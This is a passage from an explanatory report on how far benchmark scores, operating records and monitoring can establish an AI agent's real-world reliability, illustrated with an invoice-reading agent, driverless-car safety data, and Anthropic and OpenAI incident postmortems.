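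Reweighting a score this way requires a separate accuracy for each kind of invoice, and the rare kinds are the hardest to measure. A test of 200 invoices with the old mix contains about 20 handwritten ones. If the agent gets 14 of them right, the interval for handwritten invoices runs from 48% to 85%. If 40% of all invoices are handwritten, that uncertainty alone means overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 78% to 93%. A tester who expects the mix to change should therefore include more of the rare kind than a normal month would bring. If the agent gets 68 of 100 handwritten invoices right, the interval narrows to between 58% and 76%.

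If the test left out a kind of invoice, the formula has a weight for that kind but no accuracy. Suppose 5% of next month's invoices are phone photographs, and the test had none. The agent might read all of them correctly or none of them. If it gets 86% of the rest right, its overall accuracy will be between 81.7% and 86.7%, a range the wholesaler may accept. If photographs make up 30%, the range is 60.2% to 90.2%. The wholesaler can narrow it only by testing some photographs or by assuming that they resemble something already tested.

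Reweighting also assumes that accuracy within each kind of invoice stays the same. It could change if, for example, the handwritten invoices in the test were in neat capitals and next month's are scrawled. The problem extends beyond invoices. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), agent rankings and deployment decisions vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty and the choice of judge.

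### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Running the same case several times gives two quite different measures of success. One is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which researchers call pass@k. The other is the chance that all k succeed, written pass^k. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 95% chance of reading any invoice correctly has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries (pass@4) and an 81% chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4). An agent that always reads the same 95% of invoices correctly and always fails on the rest scores 95% on both. Pass@k is a fair measure when something can pick out the good answer, such as software that checks a mathematical proof, but the wholesaler has no such check.

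The wholesaler needs each invoice read only once, so its monthly error count depends on the single-try rate. Consistency also matters because suppliers keep sending nearly identical invoices. If each reading has an independent 95% chance of being correct, a supplier who sends one invoice a month has only a 54% chance of a year without mistakes.

The two measures can differ most on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have the same logic but different names, order or layout. The researchers put each question to each model six times, without tools, and estimated how often four tries at each version in a family would all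 succeed.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers in a family had to be right. The weakest model fell from 69% to 19%. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. These two causes call for different remedies. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly varied between tries, getting 97.8% right on single tries and an estimated 97.5% right four times out of four. Its score of 92.4% on whole families therefore mostly reflects particular versions that it kept getting wrong. Changing the wording or the picture exposed these failures, which repeating a question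 would rarely have done.

An AI judge classified about 73% of wrong answers as errors of visual perception. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. A second judge agreed with the first on 84% of cases. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on whole families from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

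These results also make reweighting look riskier. The categories that were easiest for people tended to be hardest for models, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. Reading text in images was among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models, which is a concern for anyone buying an invoice reader. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three variants produced 11 wrong answers in total, although reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic. A wholesaler who sorts invoices into "typed" and "handwritten" may miss the distinction that affects the agent's accuracy.

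The 86% doesn't predict performance on ordinary work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel had failed, so the exam concentrates on weak spots. Most of the 18 models were released after the questions were written, which makes the comparison between them fairer but doesn't make the questions typical. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, and nobody asked them to answer all four versions repeatedly.

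Agents that use tools show a similar gap. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They score the consistency of results on a task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails five times out of five, because both are predictable. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, even with the setting for randomness at zero wherever the researchers could control it. The agents coped well with technical faults such as timeouts, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt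 a task.

The airline benchmark results are rough because they come from only 26 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that the consistency a user needs depends on whether somebody checks the work. An agent that unpredictably fails 10% of the time may be a good assistant but would be unacceptable if nobody reviewed its work.

### From correct output to useful work

Even an agent that performs as well in use as it did in the test may save less work than its score suggests. Entering 10,000 invoices by hand takes 500 hours a month at three minutes each. If clerks spend one minute checking each invoice the agent reads and redo the faulty ones, they have about 192 hours of work at 95% accuracy and about 237 hours at 86%. The effect of this drop in accuracy depends on how much the office checks, which the test score doesn't measure. The drop adds 45 hours of work a month if clerks check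 every invoice, and puts 900 more faulty invoices into the accounts if they check none.

*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examines whether software projects would accept AI-written code that passes the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI had abandoned a month earlier. Passing the benchmark's hidden tests doesn't mean that a project would want the code, even setting aside the faults in those tests. Four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects and didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. Of the AI changes, 265 had passed the automated tests.

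The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% approval as full marks, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%. On this scale, the models' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

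The adjustment depends heavily on those 47 human changes. The Wilson interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR didn't include this uncertainty in its results. Recalculating the average gap with the ends of that interval gives about 15 and 29 points, so there is still a gap, but its size is uncertain.

Some rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other parts of the software or failed to fix the bug. Models with equal scores could differ in which of these problems their changes had. GPT-5 had 61 passing changes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse.

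METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24 points shouldn't be applied to current models. METR also found weak evidence that approval rose more slowly than test scores, but this evidence disappeared when it looked only at models that had led the field at release.

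A test can include some of these standards. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark built by more than 20 maintainers, who spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the benchmark combines hidden tests with the maintainers' own criteria for correctness, style and project conventions, and a change that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Cognition sells its own coding agent, but the design directly addresses METR's criticism. The wholesaler could do the same by having its accountants decide whether they would post each of the agent's entries unchanged.

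### The case for broad benchmarks

General benchmarks can still help predict performance on new tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A model that does well on one test therefore tends to do well on others, even on quite different subjects.

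Other studies find the same pattern. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) shows that evaluators can infer many of a model's benchmark scores from its others. It cites an analysis by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension dominates scores on 39 benchmarks.

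Usefulness has also risen along with scores. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models appear to speed up experienced developers, while early-2025 models slowed them down. The size of the effect is unclear because some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their work from the study. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes accepted into OpenAI's Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, although AI models estimated the effort.

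The correlations are less useful for choosing between similar models. If scores on two benchmarks follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that the model that scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other in about 77% of pairs. Some of those pairs are easy to rank. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation for benchmarks that cover a long period. A buyer usually chooses among this year's models, where the percentage is likely to be lower.

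Critics also doubt that one or a few general factors can explain why models do well on hard tasks and fail on easy ones. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that such factors come from too narrow a range of benchmarks and extrapolate poorly to new tests and to deployment. It favors defining a set of basic abilities in advance, as the same group did with Zhou and colleagues in *Nature* (2026). Some evidence suggests that tests closer to the job predict better. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a study in which benchmarks for particular occupations matched or beat general ones in most comparisons at predicting scores on GDPval, a test of professional work. That study covered only ten models, and it predicted scores on another test rather than performance on the job.

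The more serious limitation, which Zhu raised in the study of AI prices, is that agreement on rankings doesn't establish how often a model will succeed, and a buyer needs to know that. Epoch AI can convert a general score into an expected score on a particular benchmark, but it fits the conversion to other models' results on that benchmark. Nobody has such results for the wholesaler's invoices until somebody runs several agents on them.

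### A forecast that could fail

Since the disagreement is about prediction, researchers could settle much of it by recording forecasts before anyone sees the results. They would choose several real jobs, predict each model's success rate from its benchmark scores, and run the models on fresh work drawn at random from those jobs. They should compare these forecasts with simpler ones, such as a guess from the model's release date or a pilot with 50 of the buyer's own cases. The people who use the output should judge it, and the researchers should report errors in the predicted rates as well as in the ranking of the models. If broad benchmarks predicted the rates about as well as a pilot did, across many jobs and among models of similar strength, buyers could safely skip the pilot.

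The wholesaler can test a forecast on a small scale next month. It forecasts a score of 86% from the separate scores for typed and handwritten invoices and the expected 60/40 mix. It then draws 200 invoices of each kind at random, has people write down the correct values, and reweights the agent's results to the same mix. The margin of error is about three percentage points. If the original scores came from a large enough test and the new result is 80%, the change in mix can't explain the difference, and the wholesaler should look for a kind of invoice it hasn't scored separately or a change in the agent.

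## What can records of past performance establish?

A fresh test takes up clerks' time, so the wholesaler may prefer to rely on existing records, such as the seller's test file, last year's logs or a list of reported errors. Judging a capability claim from records, without running the system again, is called record-based validation. It takes little staff time because a program can do much of the checking, but the program can accept a record that contains no evidence.

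### A record with no test cases

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, describe a tool that manages AI agents' calls to outside suppliers. One part of it checks "substitution records", files that are meant to show that a company can replace one supplier with another while everything else stays the same. The tool accepts a record if

V = I_P ∧ I_C ∧ I_A ∧ K ∧ G(T)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all five parts must be true. The three I terms mean that the company's process, its rules on what data a supplier receives, and its rules on permitted actions are unchanged. K means that the new supplier meets the technical contract, for example by returning the required fields. G(T) means that the new supplier gave the expected result in every case in test set T.

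Waghmare and Sufi ran the check on every possible record within a small range. Each of the three I terms can be true or false, which gives eight combinations, and K doubles them to 16. The test set is empty or holds one case, whose expected and actual results can each be "pass", "fail" or "refer to a person". That gives ten possible test sets and 160 records in all. The tool accepted four. Three had a single case in which the expected and actual results matched, and the fourth had no cases.

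The fourth record got through because it contained no cases, and "every case passed" is false only if some case failed. Logicians call such a statement "vacuously true". A buyer can make the same mistake with a sales report that lists zero failures but omits the number of invoices tested.

A stricter rule that required at least one test case would have given a different result from the tool on only one record in 160. Waghmare and Sufi warn against calling this 99.4% accuracy, because they listed every combination once, regardless of how often each would occur. Empty test sets might be very rare in practice, or hurried suppliers might often submit them.

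Requiring one case solves very little, because it doesn't show where the record came from or whether anybody really ran the test. A supplier can type in a passing result, and the file will look the same as one from a real test. Two different versions of a process can also carry the same label, so an outside checker needs the files themselves.

One case is also unlikely to be representative. If the wholesaler picks one invoice at random, an agent that misreads 20% of invoices will pass 80% of the time. With 20 random invoices, its chance of a perfect score falls to about 1%. But if the seller picks invoices it knows the agent can read, the agent will pass no matter how many are used.

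### What a tamper-evident log protects

Cryptography can solve part of the provenance problem. A hash is a short string that a program computes from some data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different string. In a chained log, the program computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. Suppose the invoice agent's log lists entry 4,000 as an error, and somebody later changes it to a success. The hash of that entry and every hash after it will no longer match the originals, so anyone who kept the original final hash can tell that the log has changed. This makes the log tamper-evident, but it doesn't prevent tampering.

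This protection depends on who holds the final hash. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, a chain is still valid with its last entries cut off, so the seller could drop a bad final week unless somebody else had kept the latest hash. A chain also doesn't prove who wrote it. With no outside copy, the seller could change entry 4,000 and recompute all the later hashes in under a second. The wholesaler can prevent this by having the seller send over the latest hash every evening, after which the seller can't secretly rewrite any earlier entries.

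Chained logging also adds little delay. When Waghmare and Sufi timed their tool on one computer, writing a chained log to a file added about 0.2 milliseconds to each call.

However, the chain protects entries only after the program has written them. If the agent misreads a total and logs a success, the chain preserves the false entry. If the program never logs an invoice, the chain has no gap to show that it is missing. The wholesaler can find missing invoices by comparing the number of entries with the number of invoices it sent, but it can find false entries only by checking them against the invoices.

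Even a true and complete log may lack information a reader needs. By default, Waghmare and Sufi's tool doesn't log the values that pass through it, so nobody could check a total from the log alone. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests a related problem with 64 synthetic cases, covering eight kinds of record and eight ways of degrading them. The task was to judge whether the records were good enough to establish facts about an agent's decision, such as who acted, under what authority and on what basis. A rule that accepted any log as sufficient overstated what the records could establish in 75% of cases, and a rule that looked for a ledger did so in 50%. A method that checked each fact separately never did so, but its average accuracy was only 56%. Solozobov degraded the records on purpose, so these percentages don't show how often real logs fall short.

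### Four mismatches between records and claims

Companies and regulators usually keep records for purposes other than measuring capability. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes four mismatches that can result, using two public sources on driverless cars. California required companies that tested such cars on its roads to report their mileage and their "disengagements", when the car stopped driving itself or the test driver took over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles describes these reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. The other source is federal crash reports. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects them mainly to track defects and enforce recalls.

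A construct mismatch occurs when the recorded event differs from the capability in the claim. Suppose two companies test identical cars, and one tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. That company will report more disengagements, although its cars are just as safe. In the wholesaler's office, the number of corrections depends on both how often the agent is wrong and how carefully the clerks check.

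An exposure mismatch occurs when nobody knows how many opportunities there were for the event to happen. The federal reports have this problem because they omit mileage. The California reports included mileage, so anyone could calculate disengagements per mile. But that rate is still a poor way to rank companies, because it doesn't correct the other three mismatches.

Companies testing self-driving cars in California chose their own vehicles, routes and strategies, so one company's thousand miles could be much harder than another's. Their reports also left out simulation, private roads and some testing in other states. This is a domain mismatch, which means the record comes from different conditions than the claim covers.

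Waymo's published crash comparison, for example, covers only surface streets. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways because they had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Kelety (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the agency called the cars an "imminent hazard" there. The ban is consistent with Waymo's low crash rate on city streets, which was never evidence about freeway roadworks.

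The last type, a capture mismatch, comes from the way people define, notice and record events. Federal crash reports may be incomplete or unverified at first, companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same one. When IIHS cleaned up the federal data, it removed about a quarter of the reported crashes. Definitions also change. Until a 2025 amendment, the federal rules counted it as a crash if a driverless car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. With a higher damage threshold, the same driving can produce fewer reports. California has also adopted new reporting rules that cover more than disengagements, so its older and newer reports aren't directly comparable.

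### The evaluation contract

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* proposes an "evaluation contract", which states what must be true before anyone treats operational data as evidence for a comparison. Evaluators should first work out what evidence the claim needs, instead of starting from whatever data they have. The contract specifies the capability and the outcome that represents it, the measure of exposure, the conditions the claim covers, and how people record and classify events. It also specifies who can see the data, who chooses the comparison group, and how independent the evaluators are.

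Suppose the seller claims that the invoice agent makes fewer mistakes than the clerks used to. A contract could define a mistake as any of the ten values differing from the original document. It could count every invoice received, including those the agent passed to a person, and limit the claim to the wholesaler's current suppliers. The same reviewer would check random samples of the agent's entries and the clerks' old entries, without knowing which was which. The wholesaler would draw both samples, because the seller has an interest in the result.

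It is best to settle these terms before deployment. If the agent deletes each scan after reading it, nobody can later count the dates it got wrong.

The contract can't remove the conflict of interest of an operator that holds the data. The paper supports letting operators take part, because a rigorous evaluation would often be impossible without them, but it calls for them to disclose their methods and recommends outside audits and replication. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test whether such contracts lead to better conclusions. Somebody also still has to check the contract's assumptions, such as a statement that the clerks' error log is complete.

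### How much can a record without failures prove?

Even if a record has none of these mismatches and contains no failures, the true failure rate could be above zero, because a system that sometimes fails can pass a limited number of cases by luck.

If the system fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

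(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the agent reads 200 invoices without a mistake, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 misread invoices a month. To show that it submits a wrong bank account number at most once in 100,000 invoices, the agent would have to process 300,000 invoices without that mistake, which is 30 months of work at the wholesaler.

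*Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, motor vehicle crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n of about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to travel that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

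If there were one death, the same calculation would require about 435 million miles. Estimating the cars' fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, if their true rate equalled the human rate. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to compare injury rates. Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies can't prove before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars cause no more deaths than human drivers.

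Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles nearly match RAND's figure of 275 million, but they don't establish that Waymo's death rate is as low as the human rate. RAND's figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo's results combine deaths with serious injuries. RAND's human rate also covers all roads and all motor vehicles, including motorcycles. Leaving out motorcycles would lower the human rate and so increase the mileage required.

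The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure. If people notice only a share d of failures, the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(nd)

Suppose clerks report no wrong dates in a month with 10,000 invoices. If they notice every wrong date, the upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.03%, or three invoices. If they notice only one in ten, the limit is 0.3%, or 30 invoices. If nobody knows what share they notice, the clean record doesn't give any useful limit.

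### Cases the system never handled

A record of outcomes covers only the cases the system was allowed to handle. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the known outcome of a case. The problem is worst when people keep the hard cases away from the system.

Suppose the invoice agent handles 70% of invoices and clerks take the rest, because the agent has low confidence in its reading or the scans look bad. The agent's accuracy on the clerks' share is unknown, as it would be for a kind of invoice that a test left out. If it gets 99% of its own share right, its accuracy on all invoices could be anything from 69.3% to 99.3%. Another year of the same record would make the 99% more precise, but wouldn't reduce the 30-point spread that comes from the clerks' invoices.

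Selection can also make a system seem to improve. If clerks take over the worst scans in March, the agent's recorded accuracy will rise in April even if the software hasn't changed. A seller who pools many customers' logs will see the same effect when customers with difficult invoices cancel their contracts. The seller may then advertise the higher figure to a wholesaler whose invoices are also difficult.

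In early tests of driverless cars, safety drivers affected which failures showed up in the crash record. According to Kalra and Paddock, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes. Developers almost always had a trained person behind the wheel who could take control when a failure seemed imminent, so the crash count reflects the combined performance of the car and the driver. Developers could study each intervention to predict what the car would have done alone, but they could not observe it. IIHS avoided this problem by calculating Waymo's crash rate from driverless miles only, which excluded 25 of the 89 police-reportable crashes involving its cars.

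Missing outcomes are easier to recover when the system's decision doesn't affect them. The total on an invoice is the same whoever reads it, so the wholesaler can run the agent on the invoices that went to clerks and compare its results with the clerks' entries. This is a shadow test, in which a candidate system runs on live inputs but its outputs don't take effect. If the clerks' entries are right, the test gives a direct estimate of the agent's accuracy on those invoices.

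An employer who uses a model to reject job applicants can't do anything similar, because nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. The employer could hire a random few of the people the model would reject and see how long they stay, but this costs money and some of them may do badly. The equivalent experiment with cars would be to tell safety drivers not to intervene, which no company could justify because someone might die.

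### Observers, exposure counts and fresh cases

Defenders of operating records can reply that good studies already deal with most of these problems. An independent observer can catch failures that the operator's record misses. Waghmare and Sufi kept a separate ledger of what each supplier had actually done. In one set of failure experiments, it showed duplicated actions in 25 of 60 runs, all of which had reported success. Among the studies of driverless cars, the IIHS count comes closest to this kind of independent check, although it wasn't wholly independent.

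Two observers can estimate how many failures they both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose the wholesaler's clerks find 40 faulty invoices in a month, suppliers complain about 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The clerks found 12 of the 30 that suppliers complained about, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the faulty invoices, there were about 100, of which 42 are on neither list. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals. The method requires the two observers to find errors independently. If both tend to notice wrong totals and overlook wrong dates, the estimate will be too low.

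Exposure is easier to measure, at least in principle. The wholesaler knows how many invoices it received, and a regulator could require every driverless car company to report its mileage.

The best remedy is to check a new random sample of cases from the record. The wholesaler can draw 300 of last month's invoices at random and have someone compare the agent's entries with the original documents. If 15 are wrong, the 95% interval for the month's error rate runs from about 3% to 8%, however many errors the clerks noticed at the time. This turns part of the record into a test, and it works only if the wholesaler kept the documents. The wholesaler can also check a sample of the invoices that went to clerks, using the agent's results from a shadow test.

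These arguments are largely right. An outside count, a known denominator and a random sample would resolve many of the disputes about driverless cars and cost an ordinary office very little. But some fixes don't scale. The IIHS researchers sorted crash descriptions by hand, a method that Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, call "unsustainable" as the number of incidents grows. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says the current data collection system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring if driverless cars expand on a large scale.

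### What stays beyond repair

Later analysis cannot recover information that nobody stored. If a system's logs contain the values it read from scanned invoices but the scans were not kept, an auditor can check whether the values are consistent with one another, but not whether they match the invoices. Records also lack the outcomes that an intervention prevented. A simulation can estimate these outcomes, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the simulation matches reality.

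Very rare failures are also hard to rule out, because the system may change before the record is long enough. Suppose the seller updates the invoice agent every month, and each version reads 10,000 of the wholesaler's invoices. Even a month without mistakes can't show that the failure rate is below 0.03%. That limit may be good enough for dates, but it is weak support for a claim that the agent never submits a wrong bank account number.

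Pooling a year of versions would give the wholesaler 120,000 invoices and a limit of 0.0025%. But this assumes that no update introduced a new fault, and a fault in the latest version would barely affect the total. The seller could instead pool one month's results from 500 customers of the same size, which would give 5 million invoices for a single version and a limit of 0.6 failures per million. The wholesaler could rely on this limit only if the other customers' invoices resembled its own and their clerks noticed wrong account numbers.

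## Can falling performance be detected in time?

Suppose the invoice agent's accuracy falls from 95% to 92%. The wholesaler then gets 300 more faulty invoices a month, about ten a day, until somebody notices and fixes the cause. A month's delay may be tolerable if the errors are wrong dates, which clerks can correct later, but it is far too long if the agent is sending payments to the wrong bank accounts.

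### Why performance falls, or seems to

The wholesaler has two main ways to measure a fall. It can send the agent a probe set, a fixed set of cases with known answers, at regular intervals. It can also have clerks read a fresh random sample of live invoices and score the agent on those. The two measurements respond differently to the common causes of complaints:

| Cause | Example | Probe set score | Accuracy on fresh invoices |
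|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in serving the model | Some requests go to a badly configured server | Falls, if the probes reach that server | Falls |
| Change to the product around the model | The seller shortens the agent's instructions | Falls, if the probes go through the whole product | Falls |
| Changed inputs | More suppliers send scans | Stays the same | Falls |
| Changed tools or facts | A supplier moves to a new bank, but the agent's supplier list is old | May stay the same, because the answer key is old too | Falls |
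| Changed expectations | Clerks now want line items as well | Stays the same | Stays the same |

It is risky to treat complaints as proof that a model has got worse, because users' expectations may have changed. Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The one he was writing about was justified, because a botched upgrade at Anthropic made some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

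### Three server bugs, August and September 2025

That upgrade was part of a longer episode, which Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. There were three bugs, all in the systems that serve Claude, which Anthropic runs on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic had set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Someone who had reached a wrong server would probably be sent back to it, so a minority of users were affected much more than the average user.

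Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared, and the fix had reached the company's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September. Customers who bought the same model through Amazon Bedrock were much less exposed, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of requests. On Google's Vertex AI, misrouting stayed below 0.0004%.

The second bug came from a configuration error made on 25 August on servers that use Google's chips. Claude occasionally produced tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code. The error affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

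The third bug arrived with new code on 25 or 26 August. To choose each token, Claude's software finds the most probable candidates, and it used a fast approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The bug was hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on what else the chip was computing or whether debugging tools were on.

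Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether there were more complaints than usual and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its usual checks included benchmarks, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to a small "canary" group. The benchmarks didn't reveal the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with a change that looked routine.

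Anthropic has since built evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

### Three product changes, March and April 2026

The next episode came from changes Anthropic had made to the products around the model, mainly Claude Code, and not from the servers, as the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains. The API, the interface through which other companies' software calls Claude, was unaffected. A customer who sent probes through the API would therefore have seen no change while Claude Code got worse.

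On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. Internal tests had detected the fall in performance in this case, showing slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

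The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn, leaving Claude with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. There were also separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly, a symptom that could be measured without judging Claude's answers. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because the deletions stopped the software from reusing input it had already stored. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

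This bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later asked two of its models to review the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't.

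On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, the company ran a broader set of evaluations while removing instructions one line at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

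Anthropic gave no figures for the share of traffic affected. The three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company's evaluations did not reproduce it at first, and Anthropic says that specific examples sent in by users made the diagnosis possible. It plans to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the standing instructions, and to release risky changes gradually.

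Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its API and servers were working properly, which is an improvement on 2025. Continuous server monitoring should make this possible, but it can't catch a fault in the product built on top.

### Two episodes at OpenAI

In a less clear-cut case, OpenAI launched the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025, and more and more users then complained that the company's coding agent, Codex, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the staff's own use nor the main product statistics had shown a problem. A dedicated team spent a week testing possible explanations one by one, and the company moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers.

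The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex differently. They had connected more outside tools, and more of their sessions grew so long that the software had to replace the conversation with a summary. OpenAI confirmed in evaluations that performance fell with each summary. A fixed probe set of short tasks would have missed the part of the decline that came from these changes in use.

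The most useful step was an improved feedback command, which let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it. Tibo says the team was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

A second episode, in August 2026, is less well documented. Some ChatGPT subscribers who had selected GPT-5.6 found that a smaller model was answering. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user posted the record of a 23 August request for GPT-5.6 that went to GPT-5.5-mini. According to another subscriber's post, *August 26 Update*, OpenAI acknowledged that a fault had diverted about 3% of turns in its Pro and Thinking modes and said it had fixed the fault. But a reply in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), apparently from OpenAI's staff, says that the company may also limit access to some models because of account activity, so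 it is unclear how much of the switching was accidental. The switch was visible in the request's metadata in this case, but when it isn't, a customer needs to test which model is answering.

### How many cases a probe set needs

These faults were hard to see partly because small changes in accuracy take many cases to detect. Suppose the wholesaler tests the agent on n invoices in each of two months, with different invoices each time. If the true accuracy is p₁ in the first month and p₂ in the second, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

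SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

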